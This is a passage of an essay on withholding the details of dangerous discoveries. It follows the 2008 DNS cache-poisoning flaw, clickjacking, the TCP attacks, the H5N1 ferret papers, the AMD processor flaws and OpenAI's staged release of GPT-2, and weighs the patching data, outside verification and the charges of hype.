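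For people who could not see the evidence, Ptacek's retraction was a better sign that the flaw was real than praise from a friend of Kaminsky would have been. Ptacek had mocked the announcement in public, so endorsing it meant embarrassing himself, and he would have looked clever if the finding had turned out to be empty. But the public still had to take one more person's word, and each person briefed was another who could let the secret slip.

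Ptacek accepted that the flaw was real and dangerous, but not the secrecy. Ten days after the call, in *Re: Speculation* (Ptacek, 2008), he was still objecting to Kaminsky's "appeal to gag other researchers" and to a wave of press coverage just before Kaminsky's talk.

Kaminsky said in an interview that he should have told more people beforehand (Vamosi, 2008, *The man who changed Internet security*). He had told only a few people to prevent leaks, so most of his professional colleagues heard the news at the same time as the newspapers.

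### A guess and a confirmation

Halvar Flake, a German security researcher, argued in *DNS Speculation* (2008) that the request for silence was a mistake. Suppose someone with a general background in security needs N days to work out the flaw. A clever criminal with money at stake might need only a quarter of that. A ban on public guessing does not increase N, but it prevents everyone from finding out how small N is. If N were four, the criminal would have the answer after one day, and administrators would spend the other 29 of the 30 days believing they were safe.

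So on 21 July he published a guess. He had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text on DNS, and he warned that it was "almost certainly wrong". He correctly guessed that the attack used endless invented names and forged referrals that came with a false address. His one important mistake was to invent names outside the victim's domain, so a resolver would have ignored the false address.

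Matasano had a full explanation ready to publish once the details became public. Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, concluded that the company had posted it by accident. The post opened by saying that the secret was out and that Flake had figured out the flaw. Matasano quickly took it down, but natron (2008), in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, reported that his news reader had already saved a copy. Matasano knew the details only because Kaminsky had wanted to win over its best-known sceptic. Ptacek apologised that day, and Kaminsky told administrators to patch at once, even if it meant staying late.

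Researchers disagreed about whether Matasano had leaked anything. Sotirov (2008), in *DNS "leak"*, argued that Flake had 95 per cent of the attack and that anyone who understood DNS could have supplied the rest. A poster using the name Parity (2008), in *Re: DNS "leak"*, replied that not even Flake knew whether his idea would work, and that only Kaminsky and the people he had briefed could tell whether it was the same attack.

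Sotirov was right about the technique, since anyone with a spare server could have corrected it by trial and error. But Parity had the stronger argument. People had been guessing for two weeks, and an attacker couldn't have known which guess deserved a few days' work. Matasano's post showed which one did and corrected Flake's mistake.

Programs that carried out the attack appeared in Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security, on 23 and 24 July. The first confirmed attack came on 30 July. Somebody had poisoned a server belonging to the telephone company AT&T and was sending its users to a fake Google page full of advertisements. According to DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, the victims included the author of the first published exploit.

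Kaminsky gave his talk to a packed room on 6 August. He had told McMillan that he would deserve "every single piece of anger and distrust" if he turned up without a working attack. He now had one, and other people had already used it. Later that day a group of researchers gave him a mock award for the year's "most overhyped bug". Dai Zovi presented it, although he had accepted since the conference call that the flaw was serious. Kaminsky's colleagues now had proof that the flaw was real, but many still thought he had enjoyed the attention too much.

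The sceptics were partly right to question the finding's originality. Bellovin had pointed out in July that the basic idea was old, but two weeks later he wrote that Kaminsky had taken a known concept and done "the hard engineering work to make it feasible". Kaminsky's combination of known techniques cut the time for an attack from months to seconds.

### How many servers had a patch by the time of the leak

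The most quoted figures come from a page on Kaminsky's website where people could test their own resolver. Vamosi (2008), in *Kaminsky (finally) provides DNS flaw details*, reported that 86 per cent of those who tried it between 8 and 13 July were vulnerable, compared with 52 per cent on 24 July. These people chose to take the test, and some probably retested after patching, so the improvement may look larger than it was.

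The Austrian team had a better method because it ran the servers for addresses ending in .at, and so could see which ports the country's resolvers were using without anyone's cooperation. A resolver that never changed its port was unpatched. An update to *Patching Nameservers* (Lendl, 2008) reported that 66 per cent of busy resolvers were still unpatched by 21 July, the day of the leak. Another 15 per cent had installed the patch since the announcement, and 12 per cent had been using random ports all along. So fewer than one in five of the resolvers that needed the patch had it. Larger providers had patched faster, but unpatched machines still sent about half of all queries.

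Faber measured a different set of networks and counted home users and servers separately. The vulnerable share of home users fell from 70 to 47 per cent by the end of the first weekend, hardly changed in the second week, and levelled off after a month. The vulnerable share of servers started at 62 per cent, fell by about ten percentage points in the first week and about eight in each later week, and levelled off at around 25 per cent.

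At his talk, Kaminsky estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the internet's name servers were still vulnerable. A November survey found that roughly a quarter still did not use random ports (Prince, 2008, *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds*).

### Whether the delay helped

Attack programs appeared two days after the leak, and the first confirmed attack came a week later. If Kaminsky had published everything on 8 July and events had moved at the same speed, attacks would have begun around 17 July instead of 30 July. At eight percentage points a week, those 13 extra days let about 15 in every 100 of Faber's servers get patched before the attacks began. The 16 days lost to the leak would have let about 18 more in every 100 get patched. Faber concluded that the planned 30 days would have been enough, and since patching stopped after a month, keeping the secret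 longer would have protected few additional servers.

Secrecy could also have slowed patching if administrators were waiting for details before they acted, as Bejtlich's complaint implies. The Austrian figures allow a rough test. Before the leak, Austrian operators patched a little over one per cent of busy resolvers a day, and afterwards they were, if anything, slower. By 27 July, when the details had been public for six days and attack programs for four, the unpatched share of busy resolvers had fallen only from 66 to 62 per cent. The method counted a server as patched only after it had appeared patched on more than one day, so it missed some last-minute repairs. Even so, there was no rush to patch once the details were public.

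The publicity that annoyed Kaminsky's colleagues may have prompted more patching than the details could have. In *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure*, Kaminsky (2009) had expected half of all servers to be patched after a year, but he counted about two thirds well before then. Nobody can say how many would have been patched after a quieter announcement, because there was no comparison group.

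### Whether the patch gave the secret away

Software patches often reveal the flaw they fix, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Kaminsky and the vendors thought they had avoided this. He called random ports a "sledgehammer", which blocks a whole class of attacks without showing which one prompted the fix. In their official overview, reproduced in *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS* (Rich, 2008), the vendors described the flaw as extremely difficult to work out from the patches, but predicted that it would probably become public within weeks.

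The prediction was closer to the truth. Kaminsky acknowledges in his slides that the first person to rediscover the flaw took about two days, and that the idea of a patch nobody can reverse-engineer is "officially discredited". Hackaday's *DNS cache poisoning webcast* (2008) reported that a handful of researchers had come to Kaminsky with the exact bug and kept quiet at his request.

The patch pointed to forged replies, which narrowed the search. But Bernstein's program had contained the same protection for eight years without leading anyone to publish the attack, and Flake had worked from an introductory text. On 8 July, every specialist learned that there was a flaw to find and roughly where to look. They would have learned this from any announcement, however well the patch disguised the flaw.

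Two days is also close to the number Flake had feared. The 30 days could protect people only from criminals who needed someone else to explain the attack, not from those as capable as the first finder. Schneier (2008), in *The DNS Vulnerability*, thought the details had "undoubtedly" reached the criminal underground before the leak. Faber, who followed underground chat channels, found one reaction to the original announcement ("haha nice") and then links to the leaked explanation. The first confirmed attack came a week after the public exploits, although a careful attacker could have poisoned a cache earlier without being noticed.

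## Outside experts vouching for secret findings, 2008 to 2018

By October 2008 other security researchers were announcing serious flaws while withholding the details, and reporters were comparing them with the DNS flaw. Dan Kaminsky felt partly responsible. In the post where he warned reporters about liars, he called the scepticism towards his announcement "richly deserved", because it is too easy to invent a flaw and tell doubters that proof would be unsafe. He said he would never again hide a finding from all his colleagues. Without their review, he hadn't known which old bugs people would think he was repeating, and he had found it hard to judge impartially how serious his own bug was.

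He thought he had also put reporters in a difficult position, because they could lose the story to a competitor if they waited for a second expert to confirm a flaw, or end up advertising some company's gadget if they didn't. A dishonest company would not tell the maker of the supposedly flawed software, since the maker would expose the lie and sales would stop. Because he saw partial disclosure as a call to action, he wanted researchers who used it to say what users should do, such as install a patch.

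### The proposed council

Kaminsky offered to set up a council of experts to examine such claims under a strict confidentiality agreement. Members would need to have presented public work on the subject. He expected them to reject almost every claim, but only after hearing the finder's full technical argument. Until then critics had relied on guesswork, which he summed up as "I bet it's X and X is lame".

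A council could also have given sceptics a fairer test. A private review would carry much less risk than publication, so refusing one would look suspicious. Kaminsky suggested "He won't submit to NDA'd peer review" as the new standard rebuttal, meaning peer review under a non-disclosure agreement.

Readers of the post saw problems. One asked why anybody would confide in a council when the details might get out anyway, citing the DNS leak. Each leak gives honest finders a good reason to refuse review, which frauds can also use as an excuse.

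The same reader doubted that Kaminsky could find qualified members who had nothing to gain from hearing about flaws early. Another reader, Adam Cecchetti, warned that a single false alarm would end the council's credibility. He also expected imitators, because a marketing team whose bug the council had rejected could start its own "partial disclosure task force" and get approval there. Kaminsky replied that he would happily have submitted his own work to such a process.

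The council seems never to have reviewed a claim. In March 2009 Kaminsky and four other specialists debated partial disclosure for two hours at a conference in Boston and, according to Threatpost's *No consensus yet on partial disclosure*, "settled absolutely nothing". One of the four, Katie Moussouris of Microsoft, wanted researchers to find a way to convey urgency without hyperbole, because she thought hyperbole destroyed trust. Neither Threatpost's report nor Moussouris's own account, *Partial disclosure*, mentions a council.

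A short, fixed deadline had worked rather well. In December 2008 a team including Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens, one of the cryptographers behind the twelve election "predictions", announced a serious flaw in the system that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and promised details at a German conference at the end of the month. Other researchers complained about the teasing, but after the talk "all seemed to be forgiven", according to Threatpost's *Partial disclosure, complete disagreement*. The team had worked with browser makers on the problem beforehand, and everyone could judge the result within a few weeks.

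### Clickjacking and the TCP attacks

Kaminsky applied his standard to two current claims. On 15 September, Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman had withdrawn a conference talk about "clickjacking" because Adobe wanted time to fix one of its products. In this attack, a web page hides a button beneath something harmless, so a visitor who thinks she is playing a game may be turning on her webcam.

Adobe's request was good evidence that the attack worked, since companies do not usually volunteer to take the blame for a flaw. In Dark Reading's *Disclosure of Major New Web Clickjacking Threat Gets Deferred* (2008), Grossman said the request surprised him because he considered the flaw the browser makers' problem. Kaminsky agreed that the flaw was real and needed fixing, but thought the pair should have said nothing until Adobe had a patch.

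The details stayed secret for three weeks. Edge (2008) explained in *Partial disclosure* that the cancelled talk's name and description gave other people enough to reproduce the attack. Guy Aharonovsky, an outsider, published a demonstration on 7 October, and Hansen then released details, although many variants still had no fix.

The claim that clickjacking was new lost the most credibility. Computerwoche's *Cutting through spin of vulnerability disclosures* described it as a problem that beginners run into when they learn to stack the layers of a web page, and said that people had known about it for more than five years. Hansen had repeatedly told people that clickjacking would not destroy the internet, but in 2009 it received a Pwnie Awards nomination for most over-hyped bug, the category Kaminsky had won the year before.

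Kaminsky's other test case, which sounded far worse, was an attack on TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. The Register's *DoS attack reveals (yet another) crack in net's core* (2008) reported that Robert E. Lee and Jack Louis, of the Swedish company Outpost24, could disable almost any machine that accepts TCP connections. Two computers open a connection by exchanging three short messages, and the receiving machine then reserves memory and timers for it. The attack ties up these resources until the machine can no longer function.

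Lee said that two to four minutes of this would leave a machine useless until someone restarted it, and that all 15 versions of TCP he and Louis had tested were vulnerable. They had kept the problem secret since 2005 while they looked for a solution.

Hansen, whom Lee had briefed, called it "the most serious thing I've heard of in a month or two". At the time, Hansen was himself still withholding details about clickjacking. Robert Graham, the head of another security firm, was inclined to believe the claim after listening to an interview, because the two men had worked on TCP so closely.

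The programmer known as Fyodor, who wrote the network scanner Nmap, said that attacks of this sort had been public since 2000 or earlier. He said he would have praised Lee for publishing everything at once, or for working quietly with vendors and then publishing. But he argued that giving interviews around the world while refusing to explain the flaw was bound to cause fearmongering. Lee answered that the slides Fyodor had criticised did not contain the flaws that worried him, and invited Fyodor to join the repair effort.

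Kaminsky had not seen the evidence either, so he reasoned from what was public. He thought the attacks almost certainly worked, because Louis knew TCP better than almost anyone. But an attacker has to complete a real connection, which means using a real address, and network operators routinely block hostile addresses. He concluded that the flaws might well be both genuine and "wildly overblown".

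The coordinator, Finland's computer emergency team CERT-FI, was more useful to administrators than either side. Its first statement, *Potential TCP / IP vulnerabilities announced* (Eronen, 2008), came a day after The Register's article. CERT-FI said that filtering traffic by source address would help, whereas Lee had told reporters there was no real workaround. It did not vouch for the claim as a whole, because work on the scope and impact had only begun.

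Eleven months later, CERT-FI (2009) published its results as Microsoft and Cisco released fixes. The attacks worked, and some systems did need a restart. CERT-FI rated them between 4.3 and 7.1 on a standard ten-point severity scale, depending on the product. An attacker could knock out a single service in seconds, but disabling a whole system could take many minutes, sometimes hours. VMware's products were not vulnerable. Juniper, which makes network equipment, said that its machines recovered normally and that this was not a new class of attack.

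The review confirmed that the flaws existed but described a range of severities instead of a single alarming one. It did not settle whether the flaws were new. The case for secrecy also remained uncertain, because the hacker magazine *Phrack* had published a similar attack in June 2009, three months before the fixes. *CERT-FI statement on the Outpost24 TCP issues updated* (Laurio, 2009) relayed CERT-FI's assurance that the two attacks were not the same and that the schedule would not change. Kaminsky's estimate from public facts had proved more accurate than Lee's description of his own finding.

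### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Doctors had confirmed only about 600 human cases because H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but nearly 60 per cent of those patients had died.

Ron Fouchier, who led the team in Rotterdam, described his results at a conference in September. He said the new virus was "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus" and called this "very bad news, indeed". *New Scientist* reported that it killed the ferrets that caught it. In November Fouchier told *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His institution's website stated that researchers had found that bird flu spread more easily among humans than previously thought, though nobody had tested its spread among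 humans. Sandman (2012), in *Science versus Spin*, could find no attempt by Fouchier or his institution to correct the most frightening reports before February 2012.

The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether *Science* and *Nature* should print the two papers. The board could only advise, but it could read the manuscripts, as Kaminsky's council would have done. In December it recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others make the virus. The board's chair, Paul Keim, said he could not think of another organism "as scary as this one", according to Virology Blog. The journals and both teams agreed to the cuts.

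On 29 February 2012 Fouchier presented some of his data in public, and they were much less frightening. Cohen (2012) reported in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* that when researchers put the virus into the noses of four ferrets, it spread to three of the four animals in neighbouring cages. In a follow-up test it spread to two out of two. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air became severely ill. In another experiment, only one of eight ferrets infected through the nose developed severe disease, and none died. But six ferrets died after receiving very high doses directly into their lungs.

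Fouchier now said that the virus did not yet spread like seasonal flu, and he did not answer when *Science* asked about the contradiction. The experiments were too small to show how easily it spread, because three infections among four exposed animals are compatible with a true transmission rate from about 20 to 99 per cent.

Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both teams, said the change was "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about understanding the old data clearly. If he was right, the reviewers had needed to question the people who did the experiments as well as read the manuscripts. *Science* contacted seven of the board's 23 members after Fouchier's talk, and all said that, at first glance, it had not changed their views.

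The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Members read revised manuscripts, questioned both authors and received a classified briefing, so part of the evidence for their new advice was secret. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish in full the paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other team. Members voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some revision.

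The majority concluded that the mutations in the papers did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the information could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage cooperation with other countries. The minority read the same Fouchier manuscript and concluded that his virus appeared as harmful as the original H5N1. They doubted that the existing surveillance system could make much use of the mutations soon.

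Everyone on the board accepted that the viruses existed and spread between ferrets, and the board recognised from the start that this was new. The members disagreed about how dangerous the viruses were and whether secrecy would do more good than harm. Sandman noticed that experts' opinions on separate technical questions, such as how well ferrets predict human flu, tended to match their opinions on publication. If so, a second panel might have split differently simply because it had different members.

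One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the decision reversed. He also revealed that Fouchier had told the board about a further mutation, which was not in the paper and made it unnecessary to pass the virus repeatedly from ferret to ferret. In its report, the board told Fouchier to leave out additional information that could help someone build a virus both lethal and airborne. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggested this was the same finding, but Osterholm would not say whether it was.

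In December the board had recommended a compromise in which only scientists who needed the details would receive them. Experts at the World Health Organization concluded in February that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and export rules were another obstacle. The board therefore had to weigh publishing the methods for everyone against keeping them from health officials who might have used them. *Science* published Fouchier's revised paper in June.

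### The AMD processor flaws

On 13 March 2018 the Israeli company CTS Labs announced 13 flaws in processors made by the American company AMD. *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice* (Cutress, 2018) reported that CTS had given AMD one day's warning, compared with the usual 90. CTS published a special website and a white paper but withheld the technical details needed to reproduce the attacks.

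The short-seller Viceroy Research published a report attacking AMD on the same day. Short-sellers profit when a share price falls. TechBeacon's *AMD CPU PSP holes lead to APT SNAFU, say CTS n00bs* reported that some security commentators accused CTS of exaggerating the flaws as part of a bet against AMD's shares. CTS included a disclaimer, unusual for a report on software flaws, that its opinions were "not investment advice".

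CTS had sought an outside review before going public, a step Kaminsky regretted not taking. It gave the security firm Trail of Bits a full technical report and working attack code for each group of flaws. Trail of Bits (2018), in *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary*, confirmed that the code "worked as described on the hardware we tested", and left the final judgement of its impact to AMD.

CTS paid for this review, so outsiders had some reason to suspect a friendly verdict. But AMD had CTS's findings and could test them, so Trail of Bits would have risked quick embarrassment by approving code that didn't work. Tenable's *AMD Flaws Acknowledged* said the announcement would have been hard to take seriously without Trail of Bits' confirmation.

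AMD provided even better evidence on 20 March when it confirmed the flaws, because it had good reason to want the claims to be false. But AMD disputed how severe the flaws were. In a statement quoted by Redmond Channel Partner (2018), its technology chief, Mark Papermaster, pointed out that an attacker would first need administrator access, which already lets someone delete or change anything on the computer. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, mocked the original announcement of the flaws for the same reason.

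Matthew Garrett, a security developer, had predicted this reaction on the first day and called it a mistake, in a post collected by Firmware Security's *More on amdflaws.com* (2018). The flaws could let an intruder plant malicious software that ordinary cleaning would not remove. CTS Labs argued in *CTS-Labs Response to AMD's Initial Assessment of Vulnerabilities* that the flaws could also turn a problem on one machine into a problem for a whole network.

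AMD promised fixes within weeks, but CTS expected several of them to take months. CTS believed that one flaw, in a chip from another manufacturer, was in the hardware itself. *Israeli Security Company Attacks AMD by Publishing Zero-Day Exploits* (Schneier, 2018) included a report warning that, if CTS was right, this flaw might have no effective fix.

Running the attack code could show that the flaws existed and could be exploited, but not whether somebody else had already found them, how long the repairs would take, or whether one day's notice was wise. Trail of Bits, the reviewer, disagreed with its client CTS about the notice and had advised it to report the flaws through a computer emergency response team.

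Both sides could still cite the firm in their favour. CTS told AnandTech, in *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*, that Trail of Bits had "verified every single claim", and AMD referred its customers to Trail of Bits' post on how hard the attacks were to carry out. In that post Dan Guido, the head of Trail of Bits, said that most users faced no immediate risk. By the time he published it on 15 March, anyone betting against AMD's shares had already had two days to trade on the more alarming version.

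## GPT-2 in 2019 and the charge of publicity seeking

Trail of Bits could run CTS's attack code and see whether it worked. Eleven months later, the AI laboratory OpenAI withheld a program that writes text. Running the program on a test machine could not settle how dangerous it was, because that depended on what strangers would do with it.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI, then a non-profit in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore continue any passage. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported records on several standard tests. On one, which involves predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 cut the perplexity (roughly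 the number of equally likely words left to choose from) from 99 to 8.6, compared with 1 or 2 for people.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a paper, a model about a twelfth of the size, and the code for generating text with the smaller model.

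OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that staff had picked the samples by hand, that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. It called GPT-2 a "direct scale-up" of its previous model, so it was not claiming a new method. It described its decision to withhold the full model as "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other laboratories to reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months.

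### From an experiment to "too dangerous to release"

The next day Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, wrote in the *Independent* that the software was too dangerous to make public. The word "dangerous" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. TechRadar ran *AI news writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, and another outlet used the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

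OpenAI's representatives later explained, according to The Next Web, that they had been unsure whether this model was safe and worried about text generators in general, but had not known the model to be dangerous. Headlines reported that doubt as a finding of danger. Doubt can still justify a delay. If a harmful release would do 20 times as much harm as a delay, a laboratory should delay whenever it sees more than a 5 per cent chance of harm, so it could sensibly hold back a model it thought was 90 per cent likely to be harmless.

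OpenAI shares the blame for the headlines, because withholding the model and talking to reporters about its dangers gave headline writers nearly all the material they needed. Its email to selected reporters was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models, and The Next Web thought OpenAI should have kept the two stories apart. Its policy director, Jack Clark, also told reporters that testers had found they could produce "malicious-esque content quite easily", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019).

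When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, the security company Sophos still wrote that OpenAI had initially considered it too dangerous to release. The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT* attributed much the same words to OpenAI years later, and by 2026 sceptics were citing GPT-2 as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

### The case against OpenAI

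VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a fearmongering publicity stunt. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies.

Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained more specifically that "No researchers that I know of got to see the large model ..." He concluded that OpenAI had hyped the story on purpose. MIT Technology Review confirmed that OpenAI had let it test the tool. The Next Web pointed out that briefing reporters under an embargo is routine, but that only explains why the stories all appeared on the same day, not why outside specialists had no chance to try the model first. Reporters could see that the text was fluent, but were poorly placed to judge how far GPT-2 surpassed other models. Dan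 Kaminsky had at least convinced rival engineers before he went to the press in 2008, and he still regretted telling so few people.

The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had published a list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. It also thought the analogy to "responsible disclosure" (another name for coordinated disclosure) was misplaced, because fake news has no maker who can issue a patch and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF was right about the analogy, since the months of silence in the DNS case had a definite purpose and everyone could tell when it had been achieved.

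Other critics thought secrecy was pointless because the method was already public. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, argued that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with few resources but do little to stop malicious groups from copying it.

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a fuller case for release in *OpenAI*, published in The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas everyone now knows about Photoshop. Zhang therefore wanted the public to become familiar with GPT-2 as soon as possible.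 If OpenAI thought a short delay was necessary, he wanted it to commit to a release date.

Zhang also thought none of the samples was good enough for a criminal to use directly. In OpenAI's best-known example, about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the animals have a distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. He suspected that OpenAI had chosen such an absurd prompt to hide worse nonsense, and the unselected samples seemed to confirm this. Then Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's developers, pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang wrote in a correction that the unselected text was much closer in quality to the selected stories.

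### The case for a rehearsal

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He doubted that people could learn to distrust writing as they had learned to distrust photographs, because they use language for almost everything they tell each other. He worried less about long fake articles than about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. Somebody could use GPT-2 to write thousands of different short comments, and a two-sentence comment has little room for the kind of contradiction found in GPT-2's story about four-horned unicorns.

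Zelikman's main argument was that GPT-2 was "a good toy example", on which researchers could practise before they had to decide about something worse. This did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. Clark told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating its own because there weren't any.

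In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, answered "Frankly, I don't know" when asked whether OpenAI should release the model. He rejected the complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special. He had been warning about such models for some time, and people outside the field had taken no notice until OpenAI showed them one. He welcomed a few months of breathing space, but he expected the worst misuse to come from foreign governments, which could easily pay for a copy, while the volunteers who might build defences could not.

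Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's concern was sincere. Its charter, published nearly a year before the launch, had predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published. OpenAI also announced how often its model failed, which a company interested only in hype had little reason to do. But the announcement ended with a job advertisement, and OpenAI certainly wanted attention, which it needed in order to rehearse publication norms. Zelikman even headed one part of his defence "Legislation Needs Hype". Chollet was therefore right that OpenAI wanted publicity, but that does not show that its concern was insincere.

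CSET later recalled that in 2019 many machine-learning researchers saw a deliberate effort to create hype, while people working on AI policy were largely positive, even though they did not think GPT-2 was especially risky.

### Four models in nine months

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its decision again. In May it announced a staged release, publishing smaller versions of the model before larger ones so that it could watch for misuse. The credibility scores in the table are from OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which reported a Cornell University survey of how convincing people found each model's text.

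| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

In May, OpenAI also began sharing the unreleased models with outside researchers, which addressed Gardner's complaint from three months earlier. By August it had four research partners, including Cornell and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI still chose who got access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose, partly so that testers would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. The board would have had some of the independence that Kaminsky wanted from his council.

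A few other developers followed OpenAI's example. According to Lawfare, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large version of GROVER, a similar model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version about as large as those already public. The stated aim of OpenAI's experiment was to influence other people's behaviour, and it did, but no settled rule emerged. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, described such attempts as having had minor successes and slow progress overall.

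By November, other organisations had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. At that point, setting that example was a better reason for the remaining delay than the danger was. A staged release also requires the model to stay secret between stages, and it can leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that when Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered access to it.

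### What a copy cost

The day after the announcement, Howard had estimated the cost of training a copy of GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model took eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so it would take about 80 processors to train in the same time. Renting them would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with some trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

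Connor Leahy, a student, tried to replicate the full GPT-2 model for much less. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* reports that he spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, with free use of Google's processors. He announced that he had succeeded and would publish the model on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. He spoke with Clark, Radford and a colleague for an hour but remained unconvinced. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because he came to think that researchers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous.

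His copy turned out to produce worse text than the smallest model OpenAI had already published, so releasing it would have made almost no difference. Lawfare nevertheless described it as a replication of the full model. Readers could easily have concluded that a student with a few hundred euros had matched OpenAI.

In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet released a full-size model. It did not name the groups because the conversations involved proprietary systems, so the public had to take this claim on trust as well. By the end of the month Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, had built an open-source version of GPT-2. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent copying, because large language models were the best tools for identifying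 the text they produce.

The replications supported OpenAI's description of what the model could do and undermined the case for secrecy. Withholding GPT-2 delayed an open copy by about six months. It gave much less protection against the well-funded propagandists Howard feared, who could have trained their own copy privately at any time.

### How convincing readers found the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell showed people news articles and asked whether they were credible. In one group, 72 per cent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*. According to a footnote in OpenAI's August post, a person generated the samples and periodically selected some to show to readers. This is close to how a propagandist would work, but it makes the result weaker evidence of what the model would produce unattended.

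In the table, the score rises 0.65 points from the 355-million-parameter model to the next one, but only 0.19 from there to the full version. OpenAI treated the small final step as a reason to release the full version. This reasoning is weak in any staged release, because each model looks only slightly riskier than the last one, which is already public, and small steps can add up to a large change that nobody had to approve as a whole.

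Middlebury's researchers adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, which showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, and warned that this was too low to rely on alone. If GPT-2 wrote one online comment in 100, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human comments, only about 16 per cent of flagged comments would be machine-written.

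### No strong evidence of misuse

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

This report is only weak evidence that there had been nothing to worry about, though critics could take it as proof. People who download a model run it on their own computers, where OpenAI cannot see what they write. If a listener thinks there is an even chance that somebody misused the published models, and a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would have noticed, the report should lower the estimated chance of misuse only from 50 to about 41 per cent. The public also had only the smaller models for most of those nine months, so the lack of reported misuse could mean either that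 the precaution worked or that it was never needed.

The later history of AI propaganda does not show that OpenAI's caution was justified either. In February 2019 Clark thought the technology might be usable for disinformation if it matured, which he expected to take one or two years. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns by groups in China, Iran, Israel and Russia (Nover, *Generative influence*). The groups used OpenAI's later and much stronger models, but by the company's own analysis none of the campaigns had much impact (Defense One, 2024).

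The campaigns support the general worry about text generators, but they are weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything on 14 February 2019. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, said at the time that people can easily write fake news without AI. Showing that GPT-2 itself was dangerous would require a case where it let a propagandist do something that cheap human writers could not, and OpenAI reported no such case in 2019.

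## Rumours of secret breakthroughs inside AI companies since 2023

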